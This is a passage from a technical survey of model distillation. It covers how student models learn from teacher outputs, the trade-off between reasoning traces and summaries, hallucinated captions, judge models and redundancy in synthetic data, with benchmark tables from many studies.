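| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

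The targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. Six thousand trivia answers can't contain many of the facts in the test, so most of that gain probably came from facts LLaMA already had and learned to give in the right form. The fall from 20 to 15 may also be due to form, because the test requires a few exact words and conversations with ChatGPT teach a model to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational data and the benchmarks. If so, the broad data did less damage than it appears to in the table, although it added no measurable ability.

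"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concludes that a model gets its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. The paper's imitation data was about a thousand times smaller than LLaMA's pretraining data. It also repeats a warning from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that training a student model on answers containing facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. It advises developers of open models to build better base models.

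Gudibande and colleagues note that they used only supervised fine-tuning and simple data collection methods. Later in 2023, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues described the field as divided on whether imitation improved a model or only made its answers look better, in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*.

### Orca's explanations

Orca, which Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft published in June 2023, was the best-known reply. They argued that earlier student models had learned style because they had seen too few examples, mostly with short answers that left out the reasoning. They took their prompts from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks, and added one of 16 general instructions to each, such as a request to think step by step and justify the answer. Two closed models wrote the answers, ChatGPT for five million of these prompts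 and GPT-4 for one million.

Orca started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the largest model that Gudibande and colleagues used. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, Orca scored 49.7, Vicuna 23.3 and ChatGPT 48.9. On AGIEval, a collection of entrance and professional exams, Orca scored 41.7, Vicuna 29.3 and ChatGPT 47.2. Both test ability using questions with fixed answers, so imitating ChatGPT's tone cannot explain Orca's gains over Vicuna.

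The explanations alone may not account for Orca's results. Orca was trained on about 70 times as many examples as the Berkeley student models, and FLAN's tasks resemble the benchmarks far more than casual conversations do. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that training on targeted data works. Orca's results refute the idea that a 13-billion-parameter student can learn only style from a closed model, but they are consistent with the Berkeley group's view that broad imitation would take an enormous amount of data.

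### Reasoning traces: s1 and OpenThoughts

From late 2024, developers could train on the traces of new reasoning models. These traces often run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), asked how few traces would be enough. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly from mathematics and science, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a closed Google model, to generate a trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and questions that two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on this set in 26 minutes using 16 H100 processors.

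The student's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024 and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The researchers then made the student reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" to its trace whenever it was about to stop early, which often led it to correct a mistake. With this method, the scores reached 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond.

The choice of questions seemed to matter. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, a student trained on the 1,000 chosen questions answered 15 correctly, while one trained on 1,000 picked at random answered 11 (36.7%). A student trained on all 59,000 answered 16 (53.3%). The test is too small to rank the full set against the selection, but 59 times as much data brought no dramatic gain.

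The student can't have learned much mathematics from a thousand traces. Qwen2.5's pretraining data already contained a great deal of it, and fine-tuning on the traces apparently trained the model to use that knowledge in long solutions that include checking. Gudibande and colleagues had made a similar claim about fine-tuning, but the behaviour it brings out now raises scores on hard problems as well as improving presentation.

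More traces still help. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with open weights, along with several Qwen models trained on about 800,000 of its outputs. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It beat s1 by a large margin in competition maths and a small one in science. The two models had different teachers, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference. Muennighoff and colleagues later regenerated s1's 1,000 training traces with R1, and the student improved, so in this case the open-weight teacher was at least as useful as the closed one.

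Etash Guha and colleagues took the opposite approach to s1 in *OpenThoughts* (2025) and ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a large set of traces. They tested each step of the pipeline in order: where to get questions, how to mix the sources, which questions to keep, how many answers to collect for each, whether to filter the answers, and which teacher to use. At each step, they trained a student on a same-sized dataset for each option and kept whatever worked best before moving on.

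Questions from the best one or two sources gave better results than a mixture of eight or sixteen. Keeping the questions that a language model rated as difficult, or answered at length, worked better than the filters common in pretraining. Collecting sixteen answers to each question was a good way to enlarge the dataset. Filtering out doubtful answers did not significantly improve results.

In the comparison of teachers, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on the reasoning benchmarks. The experiments don't show why. QwQ is much closer in size to the Qwen student and also comes from the same company, so its way of writing may have been easier for the student to reproduce.

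The final dataset has 1.2 million examples, and *It's All Training* (2026) calls it a rare public resource of its kind. OpenThinker3-7B, a student model with 7 billion parameters, scored 53% on AIME 2025 and 54% on GPQA Diamond. Guha and colleagues report that it beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. That implies DeepSeek's model scored about 33%, but Epoch AI's article gives 49.1%. The lead therefore depends heavily on how the test was run, and may be closer to five points.

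Closed models dominated the early projects, and open-weight teachers became practical for reasoning in 2025:

| Project | Teacher | Teacher's weights | Student | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | Closed | GPT-3 | 82,000 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | Closed | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 |
| *False Promise*, broad data | ChatGPT | Closed | GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and 13B | About 87,000 |
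| Orca | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Closed | LLaMA 13B | 6 million |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Closed | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 32B | About 800,000 |
| OpenThoughts | QwQ-32B | Open | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million |

### What the trace adds to the answer

None of these projects shows how much of the gain comes from the traces, because they also changed the teacher, the questions or the amount of data. *It's All Training*, by researchers at the French company PleIAs and several universities, includes a cleaner test of the traces' effect. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains questions, traces and answers that small models generated from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles and other reference texts. The small models had been trained on a frontier model's outputs, so the traces derive from that model only indirectly.

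The researchers trained a model with 600 million parameters from scratch on SYNTH twice, once with the reasoning traces and once without. The questions, answers, number of tokens and training steps stayed the same. Without traces, accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0% on open-ended tasks, but only from 42.2% to 41.8% on multiple-choice tasks. The losses were concentrated in two tests, one of truthfulness (down 9.1 points) and one of nuclear engineering (down 10.0). Recall of facts fell by only half a point. The traces use special symbols for certainty and doubt, which may be why truthfulness fell so much without them. The model is tiny by current standards, but the results agree with those of the larger projects in that traces help a student model to reason and hedge but add little to what it knows.

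For larger models, the most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026), which argues for withholding exact reasoning traces from customers and supports the argument with an experiment. OpenAI shows customers a summary of the reasoning instead, and the experiment measured how much protection this gives. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the design and the scores.

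The teacher was a model of the same class as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and the other on the full traces. Both then went through a light round of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and other software, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro. These are the scores, in per cent, when the students could use the most reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

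| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The student trained on full traces scored 6 to 12 points higher in every row, but reinforcement learning made a bigger difference. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro, more than twice what the student trained on full traces had scored before it. Hiding the traces therefore slows developers who also do reinforcement learning, but doesn't come close to stopping them.

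The order reversed when the students had only about 16,000 tokens to reason in. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. A likely reason is that full traces teach a student to reason at length, so a tight limit cuts it off before it finishes. Summaries could therefore be better training data for a developer who needs cheap, quick answers.

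OpenAI has a stake in this result. It sells access to the teacher, hides the traces, and on the same day banned extracting them in new usage rules. It also supports US legislation to identify and sanction foreign groups that extract capabilities, and tighter controls on chip exports. Evidence that exact traces pass on dangerous skills strengthens the case for all of these measures. To its credit, OpenAI published the reversal, which weakens its argument, and says it will repeat the test with other students and training methods. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

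### How much computation distillation saves

Epoch AI's article estimates that training on a teacher model's outputs reduces the computation needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. For a developer with a tenth of the leading companies' computing power, that would narrow the gap but not close it.

The estimate rests on three comparisons. The first uses the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. These models needed several times less pretraining computation than models without distillation to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they needed a hundred or more times less. Epoch AI is suspicious of the MATH figure because it is much larger than the GPQA Diamond figure and comes from one narrow skill.

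The second comparison is with Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in training tokens. The third is with the "mini" models that OpenAI distilled from its larger ones. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters, yet people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

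The first of these savings is measured in computation, the second in tokens and the third in parameters. Gudibande and colleagues showed in 2023 that a smaller model can match a larger one's manner more easily than its knowledge, which makes the preference votes less reliable evidence. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and says that it only weakly supports a several-fold saving. To settle the matter, a developer would have to train a series of models with and without a teacher and compare them on a wide range of tests, but nobody has yet published such an experiment.

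Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens, few by the standards of pretraining, but the total computation also includes the student's own pretraining. A developer who downloads a Qwen model and trains it on a thousand traces relies on Alibaba's spending as well as that of the teacher's developer.

### What limits the transfer

DeepSeek's distilled models show how much depends on the student. All of them learned from the same teacher, and Epoch AI's article gives these scores:

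| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The scores fall slowly on MATH and steeply on the other two tests. The 7-billion-parameter student is 4.5 points behind its teacher on MATH and 22.4 points behind on GPQA Diamond, which requires specialist science as well as reasoning. Part of the difference arises because DeepSeek started its two smallest models from versions of Qwen that specialise in mathematics. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's mini models tend to do worse on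 tasks that depend on recalling knowledge.

*Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple, found that better teachers generally produce better students until the gap in capacity between the two becomes too wide. It also found that a student can surpass its teacher. The students in the study trained on the teacher's full probabilities, so the gap may become too wide at a different point for students trained on text.

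A student model sometimes needs no stronger teacher. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained one model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and another on its own outputs, and both reached the same score in financial reasoning. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that promotes its own financial models, and they tested only one field, but their result resembles that of Self-Instruct. When the student already has the knowledge, much of the apparent transfer from the teacher is practice in a format.

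The prompts also limit the student, which improves mainly on the kinds of task they cover. In the 2023 Natural Questions experiment, data from the same teacher raised or lowered the score depending on the questions. CNAS (2026) presents this dependence on prompts as an advantage, since a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. It also makes benchmark results hard to interpret, and Epoch AI warns that a distilled model may do well on the tests its developers had in mind and less well elsewhere. The SYNTH models match or beat the similarly sized Qwen3-0.6B on some tests of truthfulness and specialist subjects. They score well below it on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which their Wikipedia articles did not supply.

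The third limit is the one that Thinking Machines Lab described: the teacher's text never shows a student how to continue after a mistake of its own. A simple model shows why this matters more as answers get longer. Suppose the student gets a step wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ when everything before it is right. If it could always recover at once, it would make $\varepsilon n$ mistakes on average over $n$ steps. If it never recovered, step $t$ would be right only when all the steps up to $t$ were right, and the average number of wrong steps would be

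$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right)$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the student that recovers averages 0.5 mistakes over 50 steps, and the student that does not recover averages 10.9. Over 100 steps, the averages are 1 and 37.2. Doubling the number of steps doubles the mistakes for the student that recovers and more than triples them for the other.

Real students fall somewhere in between, and training on reasoning traces probably makes them better at recovering from errors. A plain answer shows only the finished solution, while a trace often shows the teacher noticing an error and going back. The gains that Muennighoff and colleagues got by adding "Wait" suggest that their student had learned to do this too. But a trace shows only the teacher's errors being corrected, and a weaker student makes different, more basic ones.

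A developer can see those errors only by letting the student make them. This is probably why feedback on the student's own attempts did much better than fine-tuning in Hong and colleagues' comparison. It also fits OpenAI's experiment, in which a light round of reinforcement learning improved both students by more than the advantage that full traces had given one over the other.

Current practice combines the two. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds three forms in the training of this year's frontier models: learning from text the teacher wrote, from the teacher's feedback on text the student wrote, and from the student's own earlier outputs. Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes fine-tuning on a frontier model's answers as the start of a long process. A developer still has to generate and filter more data and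 then do extensive reinforcement learning to approach leading open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

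## Errors and unverified content in teacher outputs

The loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ does not depend on whether the teacher's answer is true, so false statements count as much in training as correct ones. Developers usually check only a small sample of the text by hand.

A teacher's caption may mention an object that isn't in the picture, such as a bird in an empty sky, or misdescribe what is there, by calling a red car blue or counting three people where there are two. The teacher may also answer a question wrongly even though it described the image correctly. Other statements may be true but impossible to confirm from the input, such as a mention of smell or wind in a caption for a photograph. One sample caption from Zeng and colleagues names a sculpture at a Shanghai airport and the studio that designed it. A student that trains on such captions and sees only the pictures learns to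 name a designer even when it has no way of knowing the name.

The harm depends partly on whether the errors follow a pattern. The training loss is lowest when the student gives each answer the same probability as the teacher does. If a teacher names a bird species correctly 80% of the time and otherwise picks various wrong names, the student's most probable answer will still be the right one. But if the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student will learn the mistake.

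Captioners often seem to make errors by writing what captions usually contain. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) paired correct and incorrect caption sentences with unrelated images and measured the probability that Meta's Llama 4 assigned to each sentence. The incorrect sentences were more probable on average. A student trained on the captioners' text is also trained to write what is usual in captions, even when it is wrong for the image.

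### ALLaVA's check of GPT-4V's answers

Chen and colleagues tested ALLaVA's method, in which GPT-4V describes an image before answering a question about it, by manually checking answers to 100 questions from Vision-FLAN. GPT-4V's answers were right 84% of the time when it described the image first and 78% when it answered directly. The original human labels were right 88% of the time.

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error on the first figure is

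$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times 0.16}{100}}\approx 0.07$$

or about 7 points either way. An error rate of 16% would mean about 31,000 wrong answers among the 194,000 that GPT-4V wrote for Vision-FLAN questions, and the margin of error stretches that to anywhere between 17,000 and 45,000. The check did not cover the 469,000 difficult questions that GPT-4V wrote itself, where the error rate could well be higher.

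The 6-point advantage of describing first is weak evidence. With separate sets of 100 questions for each method, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points, and a reliable test would need nearly 700 questions per method. Using the same questions for both makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions on which the methods disagree matter. If the description corrected six answers and spoiled none, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 3%. For seven corrected and one spoiled it would be 7%, and for eight and two, 11%. Chen and colleagues report only the totals, so the actual split is unknown.

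The same caution applies to the 4-point gap between GPT-4V and the human labels. If the gap is real, replacing the labels with GPT-4V's explanations added around 8,000 wrong answers to the dataset.

### Hallucination rates in captions

CHAIR, an older measure of caption errors, detects objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks. It misses wrong colours and numbers, as *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) points out. Saito and colleagues instead had annotators mark every sentence as correct, incorrect or, if the image could not settle it, unknown. The table covers six of their ten captioners. Its last column is the product of the previous two and gives the average number of incorrect sentences per caption.

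| Captioner | Weights | Judged sentences per caption | Wrong sentences | Wrong sentences per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-Captioner | Open | 8.8 | 26.6% | 2.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 7.4 | 14.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 6.4 | 8.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open | 5.2 | 7.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 5.0 | 7.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3 |

The last three are too close to rank. Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 of the labels and found that 3% were wrong, which is a lot when the rates are only 6% to 8%. The rates also exclude sentences marked unknown, so they don't count claims that the image cannot confirm.

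If Share-Captioner also got one sentence in four wrong in the ShareGPT4V dataset, its 1.2 million captions there contain about 2.8 million wrong sentences. Volunteers had liked its captions about as much as GPT-4V's, but at that error rate their approval would be weak evidence that the captions were accurate.

Many of the models made errors most often in attributes such as colour and texture. They made more mistakes on illustrations and images containing text than on buildings and scenery. Within a caption, errors were most frequent in the second to fourth sentences and rarer after the sixth, where captions tend to end in general remarks. Cutting off the end of a caption, as in the ShareGPT4V experiment, therefore probably does not remove its least accurate part, although Saito and colleagues did not test GPT-4V itself.

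Evidence on GPT-4V is thinner. *RLHF-V* (2023) found that GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as the paper's own vision-language model, which was trained on human corrections. The worst 45.6% of GPT-4V's faulty responses contained 75% of its hallucinations, so a developer who could identify and drop the worst responses would remove a disproportionate share of the errors.

### Training on cleaner captions

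The largest test of cleaning teacher outputs comes from Tencent. In *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o draft captions from images and their web titles. The drafts contained many hallucinations, so people reviewed them and kept 43,408. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-VL-7B on these captions, then trained it to tell better captions from worse ones.

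For the second stage, the model wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images. A critic, built from two 72-billion-parameter models, split the captions into details, checked each detail against the image, and picked the best and worst caption of the eight. Training then used direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an image and prompt $x$, a better caption $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the loss is

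$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the model in training, $p_0$ is a frozen copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much a given change in probability counts. The loss falls as the model makes the better caption more likely relative to the worse one. Long captions contain more errors, so the researchers balanced the lengths of the better and worse captions so that the model would not simply learn to write short ones. When progress stalled, they updated the frozen copy, generated new pairs and continued training.

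The share of captions without hallucinations rose from 48.3% to 77.9%, as judged by GPT-4o. The finished captioner then generated Hunyuan-Recap100M, a dataset of 100 million captions.

Zhang and colleagues tested how cleaner data affects a student by training the same vision-language model on 20 million captions from each of several sources. One source was Qwen2-VL-7B before any of this training. Another was Recap-DataComp-1B, an earlier collection of machine-written captions, only 29.7% of which were free of hallucinations. All students received the same light fine-tuning after pretraining. The table shows the percentage of each student's own captions that were free of hallucinations, its score on the hallucination test HallusionBench, and its average score on 13 tests of general ability (calculated here from the published scores).

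| Captions used in pretraining | Clean captions, before fine-tuning | Clean captions, after fine-tuning | HallusionBench, after fine-tuning | 13 other tests, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 61.1 |
| Original Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.1 | 66.2 | 32.0 | 64.8 |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M | 73.9 | 71.9 | 36.4 | 64.9 |

The students' error rates were fairly close to those of their training data. In Recap-DataComp-1B, 29.7% of captions were clean, compared with 33.8% of its student's captions. For Hunyuan-Recap100M, the figures were 77.9% and 73.9%. Later fine-tuning on better data only partly corrected these errors.

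Comparing the last two rows is more useful for judging the effect of cleaning. The cleaner captions clearly reduced hallucinations but barely affected the other 13 tests. This agrees with the *CAPEval* regression, in which a captioner's precision did not predict how well its students understood images. Cleaning is worthwhile for developers who need trustworthy descriptions, though those who care only about general benchmarks might reasonably skip it.

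Two things weaken the evidence. The Hunyuan captions contain more background knowledge than the originals, so cleaning is not the only difference between them. And the model that judged the captions, GPT-4o, also wrote the drafts on which the captioner was first trained.

Saito and colleagues filtered captions instead of rewriting them. They generated 5 million captions with an older Qwen model, had the newer Qwen3-VL score them, and used about a million of the best to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Compared with a million captions picked at random, the filtered ones improved three of four retrieval scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points and lowered the fourth by 0.6.

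### True facts that the student does not know

Even a correct answer can make a student less accurate, if Schulman was right that a model learns to guess when trained on unfamiliar facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

They first tested what the model knew. They asked each question, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?", using ten prompts, and for each prompt they collected the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, all of them true, and tested each fine-tuned model on other questions.

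The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy elsewhere fell. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones scores about 40.6%. After it learns the unknown facts too, it scores 36.4%, slightly below the formula's value when $k$ and $u$ are both 0.

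Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of the model on unknown facts alone, and it also got worse at questions that the original model had always answered correctly. When they stopped training at the best point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, it still answered 95.6% of those questions correctly. After 50 passes, it answered 55.8%.

Stopping early therefore avoided most of the harm. Removing the unknown facts also worked and did not reduce accuracy. Keeping only the best-known facts was a mistake, however, since a model trained on those scored 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for one trained on facts that the original model got right only some of the time.

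Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that stopping early may not be enough. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and trained a small Qwen model on some of the biographies to control which facts it knew. In fine-tuning, they made all the facts of one type new, for example every degree subject, and kept the other three types familiar. After only three passes, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. It also fell, though by less, on the other types and on the real-world questions Gekhman and colleagues had used.

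Training on a mixture of new and familiar facts of the same type did much less harm than training on the same number of new facts alone. Dang and colleagues traced the effect to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when choosing the next one. After training on new facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words of the question. Adding a small number of familiar facts near the end of training largely reversed this shift.

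For distillation, the risk should be greatest when a small student learns about a specialised subject from a much larger teacher, because almost every fact may be new to the student. Checking the teacher's answers does not help, because the risk arises even when they are correct. The developer has to test what the student knows before training, as Gekhman and colleagues did, or mix in material that is already familiar to it.

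### Exact answers, unit tests and agreement

Mathematics and programming allow the strictest checks, because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against unit tests. The first release of OpenThoughts used both methods to discard reasoning traces with wrong answers. These checks cover only the end result, so a trace that reaches the right result through faulty reasoning will pass.

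When a problem has no known solution, a developer can ask the teacher several times and keep the most common answer. This removes occasional mistakes but reinforces those the teacher makes consistently. If the attempts are independent and the teacher is right 70% of the time, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. If the teacher is right 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time.

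Removing wrong answers does not reliably improve the student. Guha and colleagues tested several filters for a later version of OpenThoughts. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers, applied a filter, trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the answers that passed, and compared it with a student trained on a random half. For mathematics questions, students averaged 64.8 on maths benchmarks when trained on the random half, 61.4 when trained only on answers that a GPT model had approved, 63.7 when trained on the shortest answers, and 65.6 when trained on all 63,200 unfiltered answers. One filter scored highest for programming and another for science, but neither was clearly better than using every answer, so the final dataset has no answer filter.

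Guha and colleagues do not explain the result. One possible reason is that teachers fail mostly on hard questions, so a correctness filter removes the questions that were most useful in their other experiments. Another is that a long trace with a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps. They tested only one student model, and a larger one might respond differently.

*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a similar result for a vision-language model trained to reason. Its developers tried filtering the teacher's answers by difficulty and by length, not by correctness. Both filters made the student worse, which the developers attribute to lost variety, and they kept all 583,000 examples.

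These findings are compatible with the caption results. Wrong captions mainly made the student hallucinate more, without changing its other scores, and the OpenThoughts experiments measured only benchmark scores.

### A second model as judge

An image has no single correct caption, so most automatic checks rely on another model. Saito and colleagues gave judges one image and one sentence at a time and asked for a score from 0 to 100. Each figure in the table is the percentage chance that a random correct sentence scored higher than a random wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

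| Judge | Share-Captioner's captions | Llama 4 Scout's captions | GPT-4o's captions | GPT-5's captions | Gemini 3 Pro's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 58.9 |
| Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 81.1 | 64.7 | 71.9 | 65.1 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 78.4 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 54.2 |

Better captioners make fewer errors, but those errors are subtler and harder for every judge to detect. Judges also do worse on their own text. GPT-4o was 5 points behind the large Llama 4 when judging Share-Captioner's captions and 14 points behind when judging captions GPT-4o had written itself. Saito and colleagues also found that GPT-4o gave higher scores to its own wrong sentences than to Llama 4 Scout's.

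The weakness seems to extend to judges from the same company as the teacher. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were equally good at judging Share-Captioner, but GPT-5 fell 8 points behind on GPT-4o's captions and was clearly ahead only on Gemini's own. This is probably because models from one company share training data and methods, so the judge identifies a blurred object the same way the teacher did. Two model families are too few to confirm this, but a developer who buys captions from OpenAI would do better to check them with another company's model. Averaging two judges' scores also helps. On GPT-4o's captions, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5-mini together scored 73.9, about 4 points more than the better of the two alone.

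Judges also give higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not these are correct, and often miss wrong counts and directions. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* describes a method whose captions repeated themselves, and the repetition raised the ratings that GPT-4o, as judge, gave for both accuracy and detail.

Even an imperfect judge can lower a dataset's error rate if the developer discards most of the data. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of GPT-4o's sentences that Llama 4 Scout scored highest, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 5.0%. Out of every 1,000 sentences, this filter keeps 200, of which 10 are wrong, and discards 800, of which about 730 are correct.

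### Object detectors and human correction

Specialised programs that find objects or read text have the advantage of making different mistakes from a language model, but a detector that recognises a dog can't confirm that it is asleep. UniHD, an earlier checker in which a language model uses such programs, scored 62.6 on GPT-4o's captions in Saito and colleagues' test, against 67.7 for Llama 4 Scout without tools. Detectors may be more useful before the caption is written, as in Zeng and colleagues' pipeline.

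Zeng and colleagues also provide the best evidence on human correction. They used DPO with their 70,000 human-corrected captions, treating the corrected caption in each pair as the better one. Inspectors then compared captions of 411 images with carefully revised references and recorded how often a caption was at least as free of errors as its reference. The original Qwen2-VL-7B met this standard 52.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's captions raised the rate to 63.5%, and the human corrections raised it to 71.3%.

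Training the captioner on the corrections with DPO at first made it produce large amounts of repetitive text, and the researchers had to add two terms to the loss to stop this. They also used the corrections to train a critic that checks captions one statement at a time, so that a language model could rewrite the faulty ones. This raised the pass rate to 73.0%, a gain of about seven captions, which could easily be chance.

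## Redundancy and loss of variety

An accurate dataset can still teach a student model little if much of its content is redundant. It may contain duplicate or nearly identical photographs or questions. Its answers may share stock phrases even when their subjects differ, or include sentences that add no information. Its range of topics may also be so narrow that a million examples cover little more than ten thousand would.

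Repeated inputs are the easiest kind of redundancy to find, but they are not always useless. OpenThoughts showed this by collecting sixteen answers to each question.

### Repetition in the ShareGPT4V captions

In the supplement to *ShareGPT4V*, Chen and colleagues print six sample captions, three from GPT-4V and three from Share-Captioner, the model they trained to imitate it. Five of the six contain "the image captures". Share-Captioner describes both a blue tarp and a green building as "adding a splash of color to the scene". A brick wall in one of its captions and a wooden surface in one of GPT-4V's each provide "a rustic backdrop to the scene". Share-Captioner seems to have learned GPT-4V's stock phrases as well as its detailed descriptions.

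Chen and colleagues also charted the most common verb-noun pairs in each set of captions. In both sets, "capture" is paired with "scene", "moment" and "essence", and "add" with "touch", "splash" and "depth". They concluded that Share-Captioner's language is about as diverse as GPT-4V's. The charts support this conclusion but give no counts, and two sets can be similarly diverse because both are repetitive.

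Padding tends to come at the end of a caption. One Share-Captioner caption ends by calling the arrangement of three suitcases "a harmonious composition that is pleasing to the eye". Student models did better with GPT-4V's full captions than with truncated ones, so the extra length isn't all padding, but longer captions do make fewer claims per token. *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* (Lai, Saveris and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to split captions of three lengths into separate claims. The shortest captions averaged 2.5 claims in 10 to 15 tokens, or about one claim per five tokens. Medium captions had one per six tokens, and the longest had one per eight or more.

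The same Apple researchers measured the range of topics by counting the different things named in the captions of 17,500 images. They found more in the original web labels than in the synthetic captions. For example, a website's owner may give the make and year of a car that a captioner would only describe as red.

### N-grams, embeddings and the Vendi score

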